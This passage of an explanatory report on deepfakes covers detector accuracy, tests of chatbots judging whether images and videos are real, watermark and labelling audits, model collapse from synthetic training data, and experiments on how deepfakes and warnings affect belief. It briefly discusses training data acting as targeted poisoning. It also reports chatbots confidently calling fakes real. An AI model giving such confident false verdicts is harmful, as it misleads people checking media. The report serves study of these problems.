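| Sightengine | Commercial | 25.3% | 100% | 0.70 |
| DRCT | Free | 35.4% | 90.5% | 0.87 |
| Gemini | Chatbot | 51.9% | 95.2% | 0.70 |
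| Claude Opus 4.8 | Chatbot | 35.4% | 100% | 0.79 |
| GPT | Chatbot | 22.8% | 90.5% | 0.62 |
| GLM-5.2 | Chatbot | 89.9% | 0% | 0.47 |

The median AUC of the 24 free detectors was only about 0.57. TruthScan and Hive usually scored fakes higher than real images, but about two-thirds of the fakes still fell below the threshold of 0.5 and were missed. A customer with suitable test images could lower the threshold to catch more fakes, but this isn't possible for someone who sees only the verdict.

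The specificity figures are the least certain because they depend on only 21 real images. A tool with no false alarms on those images could still have an underlying false-alarm rate of up to about 13%. Confirming the 99.1% specificity needed in the earlier example would take about 330 real images with no false alarms. If Neural Defend's measured figures held in a collection with 1% fakes, only about 6.5% of the images it flagged would be fake.

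#### Real photographs and edited ones

Detectors that mistake real photos for AI-generated ones can do damage during a war, when people are already arguing about which pictures are genuine. In a NewsGuard audit, *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) tested five tools on 15 authentic photos related to the war in Iran. ScamAI flagged six as AI-generated, ZeroGPT three and AI or Not one. Hive and Sightengine flagged none.

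The auditors also used AI to change the meaning of each photo, for example by adding smoke over a nuclear facility. Sightengine recognised only five of these 15 altered images, while AI or Not recognised all of them. Hive again missed several, but its exact score is unclear because NewsGuard reports it as both nine images and 73%, which would be 11. As in the test by Deshmukh and colleagues, Hive and Sightengine raised few false alarms but missed many fakes.

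In a third version, the auditors asked AI only to improve the lighting and blur the background. The tools flagged between 27% and 93% of these images. A flag is correct if the user wants to know whether AI edited the image, but wrong if the user wants to know whether the event was faked. A similar edit probably explains why Hive gave a genuine video of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, a 96.9% probability of being AI-generated. People then cited the result as proof that he was dead.

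The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) describes more than 1,000 scans with over a dozen detectors and chatbots. The tools did better on real images than on fake ones, and most missed AI edits to real photos. The few that could analyse video gave mixed results. The best tools, Sensity and Resemble AI, recognised AI-generated voices and music even after heavy alteration. The newspaper does not give sensitivity or specificity for each tool, so its results are hard to compare with those of other studies.

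A detector's laboratory score is a poor guide to how well it works elsewhere. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) lists one detector with an AUC of about 0.99 on two controlled datasets but about 0.80 on WildDeepfake, which was collected from the internet. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that, in another benchmark, changing an image's quality was enough to defeat most free detectors.

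### Chatbots as verifiers

Many people now upload a suspicious picture to a chatbot and ask whether it is real. A deepfake can make the chatbot give a false answer even if no one has tampered with its training data.

A chatbot asked whether a piece of media is real may fail by refusing to answer, which leaves the user no better informed. It may admit that it cannot tell, which at least warns the user to check elsewhere. If it confidently calls a fake real, the user may be worse off than before asking.

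Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok for NewsGuard on 20 videos made with OpenAI's generator, Sora. They asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about each video, with and without its visible watermark. Without the watermark, Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-generated on 38 of the 40 questions (95%), ChatGPT on 37 (92.5%) and Gemini on 31 (78%). With it, Grok failed 30% of the time, ChatGPT 7.5% and Gemini never. Grok mistook one watermark for the logo of "Sora News", which does not exist.

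These failure rates include refusals. NewsGuard does not publish the number of refusals, but it reports that in 13% of tests Grok said it could not detect AI content, as did Gemini in 10% and ChatGPT in 2.5%. If these percentages refer to the 40 questions about unmarked videos, and every such admission counted as a failure, then Grok had 33 other failures, Gemini 27 and ChatGPT 36. Most of those were probably confident errors, since NewsGuard describes wrong and confident answers as typical. An OpenAI spokesperson told NewsGuard that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated, so admitting this would have been the right answer to nearly every question.

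NewsGuard's test included no real videos, so it measured only how often chatbots recognized fakes. A chatbot that called every video fake would have scored perfectly. The models, which The Decoder presumes were Grok 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, are also no longer current.

The later test by Deshmukh and colleagues did include real images, and it asked each model for a verdict and a probability. Six of the seven chatbot models gave a verdict on every image, so refusals do not explain their low scores. Claude Opus 4.8 judged 51 of the 79 fakes to be real but never called a real photo fake. GLM-5.2 called all 21 real photos fake. For most of these models, a "fake" verdict was a useful warning, but an image judged "real" could easily be fake.

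#### Answers from search instead of the image

A chatbot with web search can also look for reports about a picture, but the search can mislead it when the story is plausible. When Chomnalez and Marchl asked about a fake video of a US immigration agent arresting a six-year-old, ChatGPT and Gemini said that news sources confirmed the incident or were consistent with it.

Search can also correct a chatbot's error. In February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking chatbots about viral claims just before it published its own articles on them, and again afterwards. It recorded 39 major errors in five months, 33 of them before publication. In 14 of those 33, at least one chatbot accepted a fake or altered picture or video as real. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all said that an AI-generated view through the cabin window of a Ryanair plane was real. All three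 corrected the error after Full Fact's article appeared. Several other errors persisted, and such corrections help only people who ask after the article is published.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also made the opposite mistake, saying that genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated. It repeated the claim after the fact-check was online.

Full Fact does not say how many questions it asked, so readers cannot calculate an error rate from the 39 errors. Google objected that some of the models were out of date and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retried them. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used a developer connection and had supplied links to posts instead of the images. Both objections limit what the trial shows about the consumer apps, although Google retried the claims after the fact-checks had been published.

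Chatbots do not always recognise images they generated themselves. Eugenio, Romero and Chopra (2025) reported for AFP that people in the Philippines had asked a chatbot about a viral photo of a lawmaker in a corruption scandal, and the chatbot failed to identify the photo as fake even though it had generated it. Chatbots can also struggle with genuine photos. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave seven chatbots ten pictures by professional photojournalists and asked whether each was real, where and when it was taken, and where it came from. According to AFP, all seven failed to identify the photos' origins correctly. Identifying a photo's origin is harder than recognising AI content, but users often need it because many misleading posts use real footage with a false caption.

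### Watermarks and signed records

A checker can look for a mark that the generator left in an image instead of judging the image by its appearance. Google's SynthID adds an invisible pattern as the generator creates the image, and a matching detector can read the pattern later. C2PA, an industry standard, attaches a record to the file, called Content Credentials, that states which tool made the file and how it was edited. A cryptographic signature reveals tampering with the record, but removing the record is much easier than altering it undetected, because a screenshot of the image doesn't include it.

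A valid mark is strong evidence of where a file came from, and false alarms should be rare enough to avoid most of the base-rate problem. The lack of a mark is only weak evidence that a file is real, because the generator may never have added one or someone may have removed it. A record of the file's origin also does not show whether its caption is true.

Gemini missed most of the unmarked Sora videos, but Chomnalez and Marchl also gave it five images from Google's own generator, with the visible watermark removed, and it recognised all five. Google says that the Gemini app can read SynthID, its invisible watermark, which would explain the result. Five images are too few to estimate how often this method fails. The method also doesn't help with another company's generator unless that company uses the same watermark.

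Ordinary users benefit only if the generator adds a mark, the mark survives uploading, and the platform reads it and shows a label. If each of these three steps worked 80% of the time, only about half of AI content would be labeled.

In an October 2025 test, Indicator published 516 AI-made posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the largest share, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators. A C2PA representative said many platforms read the provenance records but sometimes use them only internally.

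In March 2026, Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 new images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved.

Whether AI-generated content was labelled depended largely on the combination of generator and platform. According to the IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models. But LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some Meta AI images that Instagram recognised. Meta marks its images with an IPTC metadata tag, but Indicator found that Meta did not seem to add Content Credentials.

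These audits used tools from companies that had promised to mark their output, so they probably overstate how much AI content gets a label in general. In 2025, AI Forensics examined posts already in circulation and found labels on about half of the AI-made posts in TikTok search results and 23% of those on Instagram, although the Instagram figure comes from only 13 posts.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI output in a machine-readable form, as Indicator explains in its guide to AI labels, and California, India, South Korea and Vietnam have also adopted or prepared labelling rules. These rules are hard to enforce against someone who runs a free generator on their own computer and switches the marking off.

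## What happens to models trained on AI-generated media?

In experiments, models trained only on the output of earlier models get worse from one round to the next. Models also trained on the original data usually degrade much less. By August 2026, about a quarter of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, so this matters to anyone who trains on web data. Most of the evidence concerns synthetic data in general, and none of the experiments below used deepfakes collected from the internet.

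### Contamination without an attacker

Scrapers collect deepfakes and other AI output, and later models train on them. This data feedback loop can occur without an attacker. Barrett and colleagues warn that models then increasingly learn from other models' answers instead of people's, and that deliberate poisoning becomes easier.

To measure how ordinary AI output affects models, researchers train a series of them, each partly or wholly on the output of the one before, and track how error and variety change. A poisoning experiment usually has a known dose, a chosen target and a single training run, but ordinary AI output has no trigger or target, so researchers can't measure an attack success rate. The measured effect depends heavily on the baseline. A late model in the series may be about as good as the first one but much worse than a model trained on the same amount of real data.

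### The simplest case of collapse

Model collapse can happen even in a model with only two parameters, a mean and a variance. Suppose people's heights follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance σ², the average squared distance from the mean. Someone measures n people, fits a bell curve to their heights, and discards the measurements. They then draw n artificial heights from the fitted curve, fit a new curve to those, and repeat.

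The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the curve that makes the sample most probable. It measures spread around the sample's own mean, which is always at least as close to the sample as the true mean is. The fitted variance is therefore slightly too small on average:

expected variance after one round = σ² × (1 − 1/n)

Each later round loses the same fraction again:

expected variance after t rounds = σ² × (1 − 1/n)^t

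With 100 heights per round, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). With 1,000 heights per round, about 90% would be left.

Extreme values disappear first. Initially, about one person in 370 is more than three standard deviations from the mean. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the mean doesn't change, only about one in 1.4 million is that far from the mean. In practice the mean drifts too, because each sample mean is slightly off and no later round corrects the error. After 100 rounds, the mean has typically moved about 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

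The 37% figure is an average, and a few runs with unusually wide curves pull it up. A typical run keeps only about 13%. The same skew explains a surprising theorem in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses an unbiased variance estimate, so the expected variance never falls, but it proves that the variance in an individual run still shrinks to zero with probability 1.

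Rare facts can vanish much faster than the overall spread of the data shrinks. If a fact appears in one of every n documents, a new sample of n documents has about a 37% chance of missing it, because (1 − 1/n)^n ≈ 0.37. A model trained only on a sample that misses the fact can't pass it on.

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) examines how much data is needed to prevent collapse. In the height example, if the sample started at 100 and doubled every round, the expected variance would never fall by more than about 2% in total.

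### Keeping the original data

The result changes if each new batch joins the old data instead of replacing it. The mean shows why, if we assume for simplicity that the spread is known and fixed. The first sample mean has an expected squared error of σ²/n. When every batch replaces the last, each round adds the same amount again:

expected squared error after t rounds = (σ²/n) × t

If the data accumulates, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the total. Its random error moves the overall mean only 1/i as far, which adds 1/i² as much squared error:

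expected squared error after t rounds = (σ²/n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times its first-round value if each new batch replaces the last, but only 1.63 times if the batches accumulate.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved the same bound for linear regression, in which a model learns to predict a number from several inputs. They also considered discarding the old data but making each synthetic batch larger than the last, so that the total amount matches the case where old data is kept. The error then grows slowly but without limit, reaching about 5.2 times its first-round value after 100 rounds. Extra synthetic data alone therefore does not keep the error bounded.

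Even when the error stays bounded, training on synthetic data instead of new real data can make a model much less accurate. In the example of the mean, 100 batches of real data would reduce the squared error to a hundredth of its first-round value, while accumulating synthetic batches would raise it by 63%. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also notes that accumulating too much synthetic data can produce a worse model than training on real data alone.

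### Experiments on language models

Shumailov and colleagues tested OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They fine-tuned the next model on this artificial dataset, which was as large as the original. They repeated the process for several generations and ran each experiment five times.

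When the researchers kept none of the original data, average perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose from 20 to 28. The paper's wording is slightly ambiguous, and elsewhere it gives 34 for the model fine-tuned on real articles. But a 40% rise fits the range of 12.5% to 50% that other researchers read from a graph in an earlier version. Perplexity was 115 before any fine-tuning, so the later models still learned a good deal from generated text. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, the models got only slightly worse. Those models also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the real text.

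The samples look worse than the averages suggest. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models produced less varied text, mostly text that the first model was likely to produce, but they also made new kinds of errors that the first model would never have made.

The researchers' method of generating text may have sped up collapse. They used beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so tends to leave out unusual ones. In the experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, error also rose faster when the models sampled text less randomly.

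Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. In each round, the latest model generated a new set of stories the same size as the original. The error on test stories rose for every model when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had generated the original stories, so the "real" data was also synthetic, and its simple language may have been easier to preserve than ordinary web text.

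Accumulation worked less well for images. The same team trained a simple image generator on celebrity photographs. With replacement, it eventually produced nearly the same face every time. Its error still rose with accumulation, though far more slowly. The faces continued to vary in major features such as gender but seemed to lose details such as glasses.

### An image generator retrained on its own faces

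In *Nepotistically Trained Generative Image Models Collapse*, Bohacek and Farid (2023) used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a new face from each of 900 real photographs of faces, 30 from each of 30 combinations of age, race and gender. They retrained the model on these pictures, generated another 900 with it, and continued for five rounds. In other runs, they retrained the model on a mix of generated and real faces.

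Generated faces made up 3.3%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the retraining set. Quality improved slightly in the first round, but by the fifth, retraining led to badly distorted faces at every percentage, even at 3.3%, where only 30 of the 900 pictures were synthetic. Retraining on real faces alone caused no such damage, so the dataset's small size can't be the whole explanation.

The researchers tried to prevent the collapse by matching the colours of generated faces to those of real ones and, in a separate run, by removing the generated faces with obvious flaws. The model collapsed just as quickly both times. The damage also spread beyond faces. A model retrained with 25% generated faces often produced the same strange textures in other scenes, such as a dog walker in a field of sunflowers.

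Bohacek and Farid then retrained the 25% model on real faces for five more rounds, and it partly recovered. Its Fréchet Inception Distance returned to the original level. They write that its CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its caption, "almost recovers", but the published averages are 27.3 after retraining and 35.1 for the original model. Some faces looked better, but others were still distorted.

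The 3.3% result is more relevant to people who repeatedly fine-tune a model on a small collection that includes its own output than to developers who train a new model on hundreds of millions of images. In each round of the experiment, the model saw each of the 900 pictures, including the synthetic faces, 50 times. Training on hundreds of millions of images would dilute any one model's quirks far more, so the result does not mean that every image generator will fail once 3.3% of its training data is synthetic.

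### What counts as collapse?

Researchers disagree partly because they use the term "model collapse" for different things. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 publications and found eight definitions. Some require average error to increase, to increase catastrophically, or to keep increasing without limit. Others concern a loss of variety, such as shrinking variance or the disappearance of rare cases. Another is that extra data improves a model less than it should.

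Model collapse has so many definitions that two teams can disagree about whether the same graph shows it. In one study of an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran the study called this collapse because the model had got worse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that the most alarming experiments are unrealistic. Developers don't delete existing web data after training a model, and Meta's Llama training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens to 15 trillion over three generations. In one simple mathematical model of collapse, the time until every output is identical grows with the amount and variety of data. The team calculates that with datasets as large as the public web, people could train trillions of models before noticing the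 start of total collapse. They still expect models to lose some rare material but can't say how much or how quickly.

#### Strong model collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. For a simple kind of linear regression with plenty of data, they showed that

error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

Here σ² is the noise in the data, d the number of inputs, n the number of training examples and p the synthetic share, while c² measures how much the synthetic data differs from the real data. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows but the second doesn't, so beyond some point, collecting more data of the same mixture hardly helps. The second term grows with the square of the synthetic share, as simple theory predicts for deliberately poisoned data.

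The paper gives 1% as an example of a share that can cause this problem, but the formula has no threshold at 1%. The larger the share, the less data it takes for the problem to become noticeable. If σ² and c² are both 1 and d is 100, the two terms are equal at a million examples when p is 1%, and at about 1,700 when p is 24%. If the synthetic data is very good, c² is close to zero and even a large share does little damage.

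Dohmatob and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on mixtures of original and generated stories. Even moderate amounts of generated text made the model improve more slowly as training data was added. The researchers expect progress to stop eventually, but the experiment did not show a clear plateau. In another test using only generated stories, larger models did better than smaller ones below about 10 billion training tokens and worse above about 30 billion.

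The two theorems can both be true. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' work, the error stays below a fixed limit but does not fall as synthetic data accumulates. They say this avoids collapse because the error is bounded, whereas Dohmatob and colleagues would call it collapse because the extra data brings no improvement. The second definition may be more useful to a developer who pays for that data.

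### How much of the web is AI-generated?

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* gives the broadest recent estimate. The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots dating from January 2019 to August 2026. They ran two AI-text detectors, counted flags on pages from before 2022 as false alarms, and measured missed cases on texts of known origin. After correcting for both kinds of error, they estimated that 24% of pages in the latest snapshot contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The share was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English.

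*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used one of the same detectors but flagged only 10% of English pages from July 2026. The paper does not correct for the detector's errors, but ordinary corrections would not close the gap. The detector flagged about 1% of .com pages from before ChatGPT, which suggests a false-alarm rate of around 1%. At that rate, if the true share was 32.8%, it must have caught only about 28% of the AI pages. On a standard benchmark, the other team's version of the detector caught 72% of fully AI-generated English texts.

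The cut-off probably explains part of the difference. The other team's version of the detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of older English-only pages, so it was apparently set to react to weaker signs of AI. That setting would also catch more pages that a person wrote and a chatbot lightly edited. Reasonable estimates of the AI share of English pages could range from a tenth to a third, depending on how much chatbot editing makes a page count as AI.

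Estimates are higher for new pages than for the web as a whole, which still contains a lot of old text. Bestvater and colleagues flagged more than a third of dated pages published after ChatGPT's release. However, the Pew Research Center, which published their analysis, says that only 10–15% of pages carry a date and that these are not a random subset. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) instead used the Internet Archive, taking 33 monthly samples of English-language websites, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. The firm Graphite analysed 65,000 articles published between 2020 and 2025, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

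| Source | Material | Detector | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected for errors | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | Open Pangram | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated English pages published after ChatGPT's release | Open Pangram | More than a third |
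| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language websites, mid-2025 | Pangram v3 | 35% |
| Graphite, reported by Axios | New articles since late 2024 | Surfer | About half |

These figures are far below a 2022 Europol estimate, cited by Axios, that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. They cover only text, so they don't measure how much of an image generator's training data is synthetic.

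### Filtering and checking synthetic data

Developers can try to remove AI text before training. On English pages, a detector that catches 72% of AI text and wrongly flags 4.5% of human text would reduce the share of AI text from 32.8% to about 13%. The same detector caught only 36% of non-English AI text in tests, so it would reduce a 17% share on non-English pages only to about 12%. A newer commercial version caught 71% of the non-English AI texts and flagged just two of 20,100 pages from before 2022, so developers who can pay for it can filter better.

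Developers also generate training data on purpose, so removing all AI text may not be the best aim. The origin of synthetic data can matter more than its share of the training data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. It shows that a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if the data comes from a model that learned only from stable sources, but that a model collapses if it learns, even indirectly, from one that has no stable source.

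Filtering for quality can make the loss of variety worse. In the height example, if someone discards the most unusual 5% of artificial heights in each round, the variance falls by about 24% per round, even with unlimited samples. After ten rounds, about 6% of the original variance is left. In Bohacek and Farid's experiment, removing flawed faces did not prevent collapse.

Checking outputs against outside evidence is more promising because it can correct errors the generating model would otherwise pass on. For example, a program can check the answer to a maths problem even if the method is rare. Stories and portraits are harder to verify. Even perfect checking would not restore a correct but rare answer that the model had stopped producing.

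Other researchers have proposed giving real and synthetic data different weights. Dohmatob and colleagues found that this doesn't solve the problem in their regression model, where the best weight for poor synthetic data approaches zero as the dataset grows. Using several different models may help preserve variety, as *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues.

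### Do deployed models show damage?

Shumailov and colleagues trained each new model on data that was 90% or 100% synthetic. In the accumulation experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, the synthetic share was 50% in the second round and 80% by the fifth. The synthetic share of the whole web, estimated at 24%, is well below these levels. It is above the lowest shares that Bohacek and Farid tested, but their repeated retraining on small datasets is a poor model of pretraining.

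AI text on the web also differs from the data used in experiments. It comes from many models, people choose what to publish, and an AI-edited page may still contain a person's facts and ideas. Its share ranges from 11.6% on the best-connected sites to 27.5% on the least connected, and is about 6% on .gov and .edu pages. A developer who favours established sources would therefore collect less of it. This advantage may not last, because the share among English-only pages has been rising by 10.8 percentage points a year. At that rate, it would reach half in early 2028.

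None of these experiments tested whether AI text on the web has damaged a deployed model. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that models have been improving, which counts against general collapse so far but doesn't rule out losses in rare languages or obscure subjects, which average scores can hide. They also cite several studies that found falling diversity in AI output, but this doesn't prove that AI text in the training data is responsible, because developers change the data, model size and post-training methods at the same time.

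Training data from the web may already be losing variety. According to The Decoder, Dolezal and colleagues tested six common fears about AI text online and found support for two. New websites had become more alike in meaning and more positive in tone. A model trained on them could pick up both changes even if it learned no false facts.

### How much of this applies to deepfakes?

Very little of this evidence concerns deepfakes directly. Bohacek and Farid come closest, because their generator made realistic faces from photographs of real people. But the captions gave only age, race and gender, so no image was presented as a named person doing something. The other experiments used stories, encyclopedia text, celebrity photographs, handwritten digits or simulated numbers.

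A convincing deepfake might barely change the usual measures of collapse. If a fake photo of a politician taking a bribe looks real and matches its caption, it could score well on both image-quality measures that Bohacek and Farid used. A model trained on it could still learn to falsely associate the politician with bribery. This is closer to targeted poisoning than to collapse, even if the person who posted the fake never thought about AI training.

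Deepfakes are also unlikely to make up a large share of a general image collection. If a scraper had added all of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted in eleven days to a dataset of 400 million, they would have made up about 1% of it, and many were not deepfakes. The share could be much higher among images of one person. If someone had 20 real photos and 200 deepfakes online, most of the images of them in a scraped dataset would be fake, regardless of the dataset's size.

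## What do deepfakes and poisoned answers do to people's trust?

In experiments, a deepfake can make people think worse of the person it shows even when they know it is fake. Experiments that also measure general trust in the news mostly find little or no effect on it. The effect of poisoned answers on trust in chatbots is harder to judge, because the audits of planted claims tested the chatbots, not their users.

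### Belief, trust and reliance

Researchers use the word "trust" for at least four outcomes. Belief in one item is whether a viewer thinks a particular video shows a real event. Trust in news is a general attitude, which surveys often measure by asking how much people agree with a statement such as "I trust the media". Trust in AI systems is a similar attitude towards a chatbot or the company behind it. Reliance is what people do, such as acting on a chatbot's answer or renewing a newspaper subscription.

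These outcomes can change separately. Someone may reject one video without losing trust in the news, or tell a survey that chatbots are unreliable but still ask one about a rash. Even belief in one item has several parts. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler argue in *Beyond Credibility* that researchers who only ask how credible a video seems will miss the false beliefs and changed attitudes it can cause.

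### When less trust is an improvement

Losing trust in a source is a good thing if the source is often wrong. To tell healthy doubt from indiscriminate doubt, researchers measure discernment:

discernment = share of true items believed − share of false items believed

Suppose someone believes 80% of true stories and 40% of false ones. Their discernment is the gap between the two, 40 percentage points. After a media literacy course, they believe 75% of true stories and 20% of false ones. They trust the news less, but their discernment has risen to 55 points. If the course had lowered both figures by 20 points, their discernment would have stayed at 40, and they would only have become more sceptical of everything.

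The formula also works for deepfakes. For the students in the *DF26* experiment, discernment was 76.0% − 47.4% = 28.6 points.

Discernment gives true and false items equal weight, but people do not encounter them equally often. *Echoes of Doubt*, a study of lessons about generative AI, notes that people encounter misinformation less often than many assume. If 10 of every 1,000 stories are false, the course in the example would stop its student from believing two false stories but also make them reject about 50 more true ones. Whether the course does more good than harm depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

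An experiment that shows people only fakes cannot measure discernment, because participants who believe fewer of them may simply have started to doubt everything.

### What a deepfake does to belief

An early experiment, published in 2020, used a well-known deepfake of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. The researchers randomly assigned 2,005 people in Britain to watch one of three versions. Two were short clips that did not reveal that the video was fake. The third was the full video, which ends by showing that the comedian Jordan Peele supplied Obama's words. Participants then answered whether Obama had ever used that insult against Trump.

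The short clips left more people unsure than the full video did, but they did not fool more people. Of those who saw the 4-second clip, 35% answered "don't know", as did 37% of those who saw the 26-second clip and 27.5% of those who saw the full video. About 15%, 16% and 17%, respectively, answered yes.

Later papers cite this experiment as evidence that deepfakes reduce trust in news, but the effect was tiny. On a four-point scale, people who were unsure about the video trusted news on social media 0.175 points less than others, after the researchers had allowed for how much each person trusted it beforehand. The short clips raised the share of unsure people by 8.5 percentage points, so the estimated effect through uncertainty was

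0.085 × (−0.175) ≈ −0.015 points

The clips had no other detectable effect on trust. The researchers randomly assigned the videos but could not randomly assign uncertainty, and people who tend to answer "don't know" may differ from others in ways that affect their trust. Everyone also saw some version of the deepfake, so the small difference could mean that the full video's explanation raised trust rather than that the short clips lowered it.

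*Deepfakes’ Cognitive, Emotional, and Behavioral Impact* (Kang and Valadez, 2025) combined 24 experiments involving 20,685 participants from ten countries. The clearest effect of deepfakes was to heighten emotions. They stirred stronger feelings than ordinary video or text but did not always deceive people, according to *Feeling more and believing less*, an account from Kang's university, UT San Antonio. Participants with more media literacy found deepfakes less credible and were less willing to share them. Willingness to share is only a stated intention, and Kang wants researchers to study behaviour such as voting and financial decisions.

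A larger synthesis from the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE) also covers AI-written text. It draws on 60 measured effects and 33,801 participants, according to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*. People in more recent studies rated false AI-written text as more credible than people in earlier studies did, but they were more sceptical of fake images and video. People may have learned to doubt what they see, but the materials also changed from study to study. Growing doubt about fakes shows better discernment only if belief in real footage has not also fallen.

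It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the deepfake itself rather than the false story it tells. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of 22 papers, found that many experiments had no comparison group given the same sort of falsehood in another form, such as text. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025) made that comparison, and people found the deepfakes about as credible as misinformation in text or audio.

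How often people see a claim may affect their belief in it more than the medium does. NTU Singapore's *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe their claims* (2025) describes a survey of 8,070 people about a viral deepfake in which Kim Kardashian seems to admit manipulating people online for money. Those who had already seen it on social media were more likely to believe the claim. Despite the title, the survey cannot show that seeing the video caused the belief, because people who already disliked Kardashian may have been more likely to come across it.

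### Do warnings cancel the effect?

Labelling rules such as those in the EU's AI Act are based on the assumption that people will disregard a deepfake once they know it is fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested this assumption in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. The researchers made the videos themselves, so no participant could have seen them before.

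In the second experiment, a fictional local official called John Carter appeared to admit taking a bribe. Some participants saw a real recording of an actor, and others saw a deepfake with the same script. Before the video, some read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and some read a specific warning that this video was a deepfake. After watching, participants rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

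| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| Deepfake | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

A control group saw a version in which background noise hid the confession, and gave an average guilt rating of −0.29. Compared with that group, the deepfake raised the rating by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 points with a specific warning, so the warning removed a little over 60% of the effect. That percentage is rough because the groups had only 34 to 48 people each.

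Some participants' guilt ratings stayed high because they did not believe the warning, but that explains only part of the remaining effect. In each of the three experiments, roughly half of the participants who were warned and agreed the video was fake still cited its content as a reason for thinking the person guilty. Clark and Lewandowsky concede that the fictional setting may have contributed. A participant who knows that Carter doesn't exist may treat the confession as part of the story, much as a film viewer accepts that a character committed a crime.

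The general warning did not make people more likely to think the video was fake, but it lowered the guilt rating for the real recording from 2.18 to 1.49. The gap in guilt ratings between the real and fake videos, which can serve as a measure of discernment, was 0.04 points without a warning and 0.76 with the general one. People may have become better judges as well as more doubtful. But the wider gap could be chance, because the statistical test did not establish that warnings affected the two videos differently. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings because such warnings may make people cynical about all video.

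A correct specific label does better by this measure. A labelled deepfake scored 0.62 and an unlabelled real video scored 2.18, a gap of 1.56 points. But when the researchers falsely labelled the real video as a deepfake, its rating fell to 1.29, so a platform that mislabels genuine evidence weakens it.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments with 1,250 British participants each. A deepfake witness accused a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. In the first experiment, a specific warning had a large effect, lowering the politician's guilt score by about 0.8 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely people's answers vary). But warned participants still thought him more guilty than people who had only read a description of the crash did.

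In the second experiment, a narrator introduced the witness as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The warning lowered guilt scores by about 0.7 SD when the witness was a doctor but by only 0.3 SD when she was a convicted fraudster, probably because people already believed the fraudster less. Together, the warning and the bad reputation cut the deepfake's effect by only about half. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people who disbelieve the witness have no other explanation for the crash, so they fall back on the one they have heard.

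Warned participants also rated the narrator's introduction as less reliable, although the warning was about the video. Doubt about a fake can therefore spread to the information around it.

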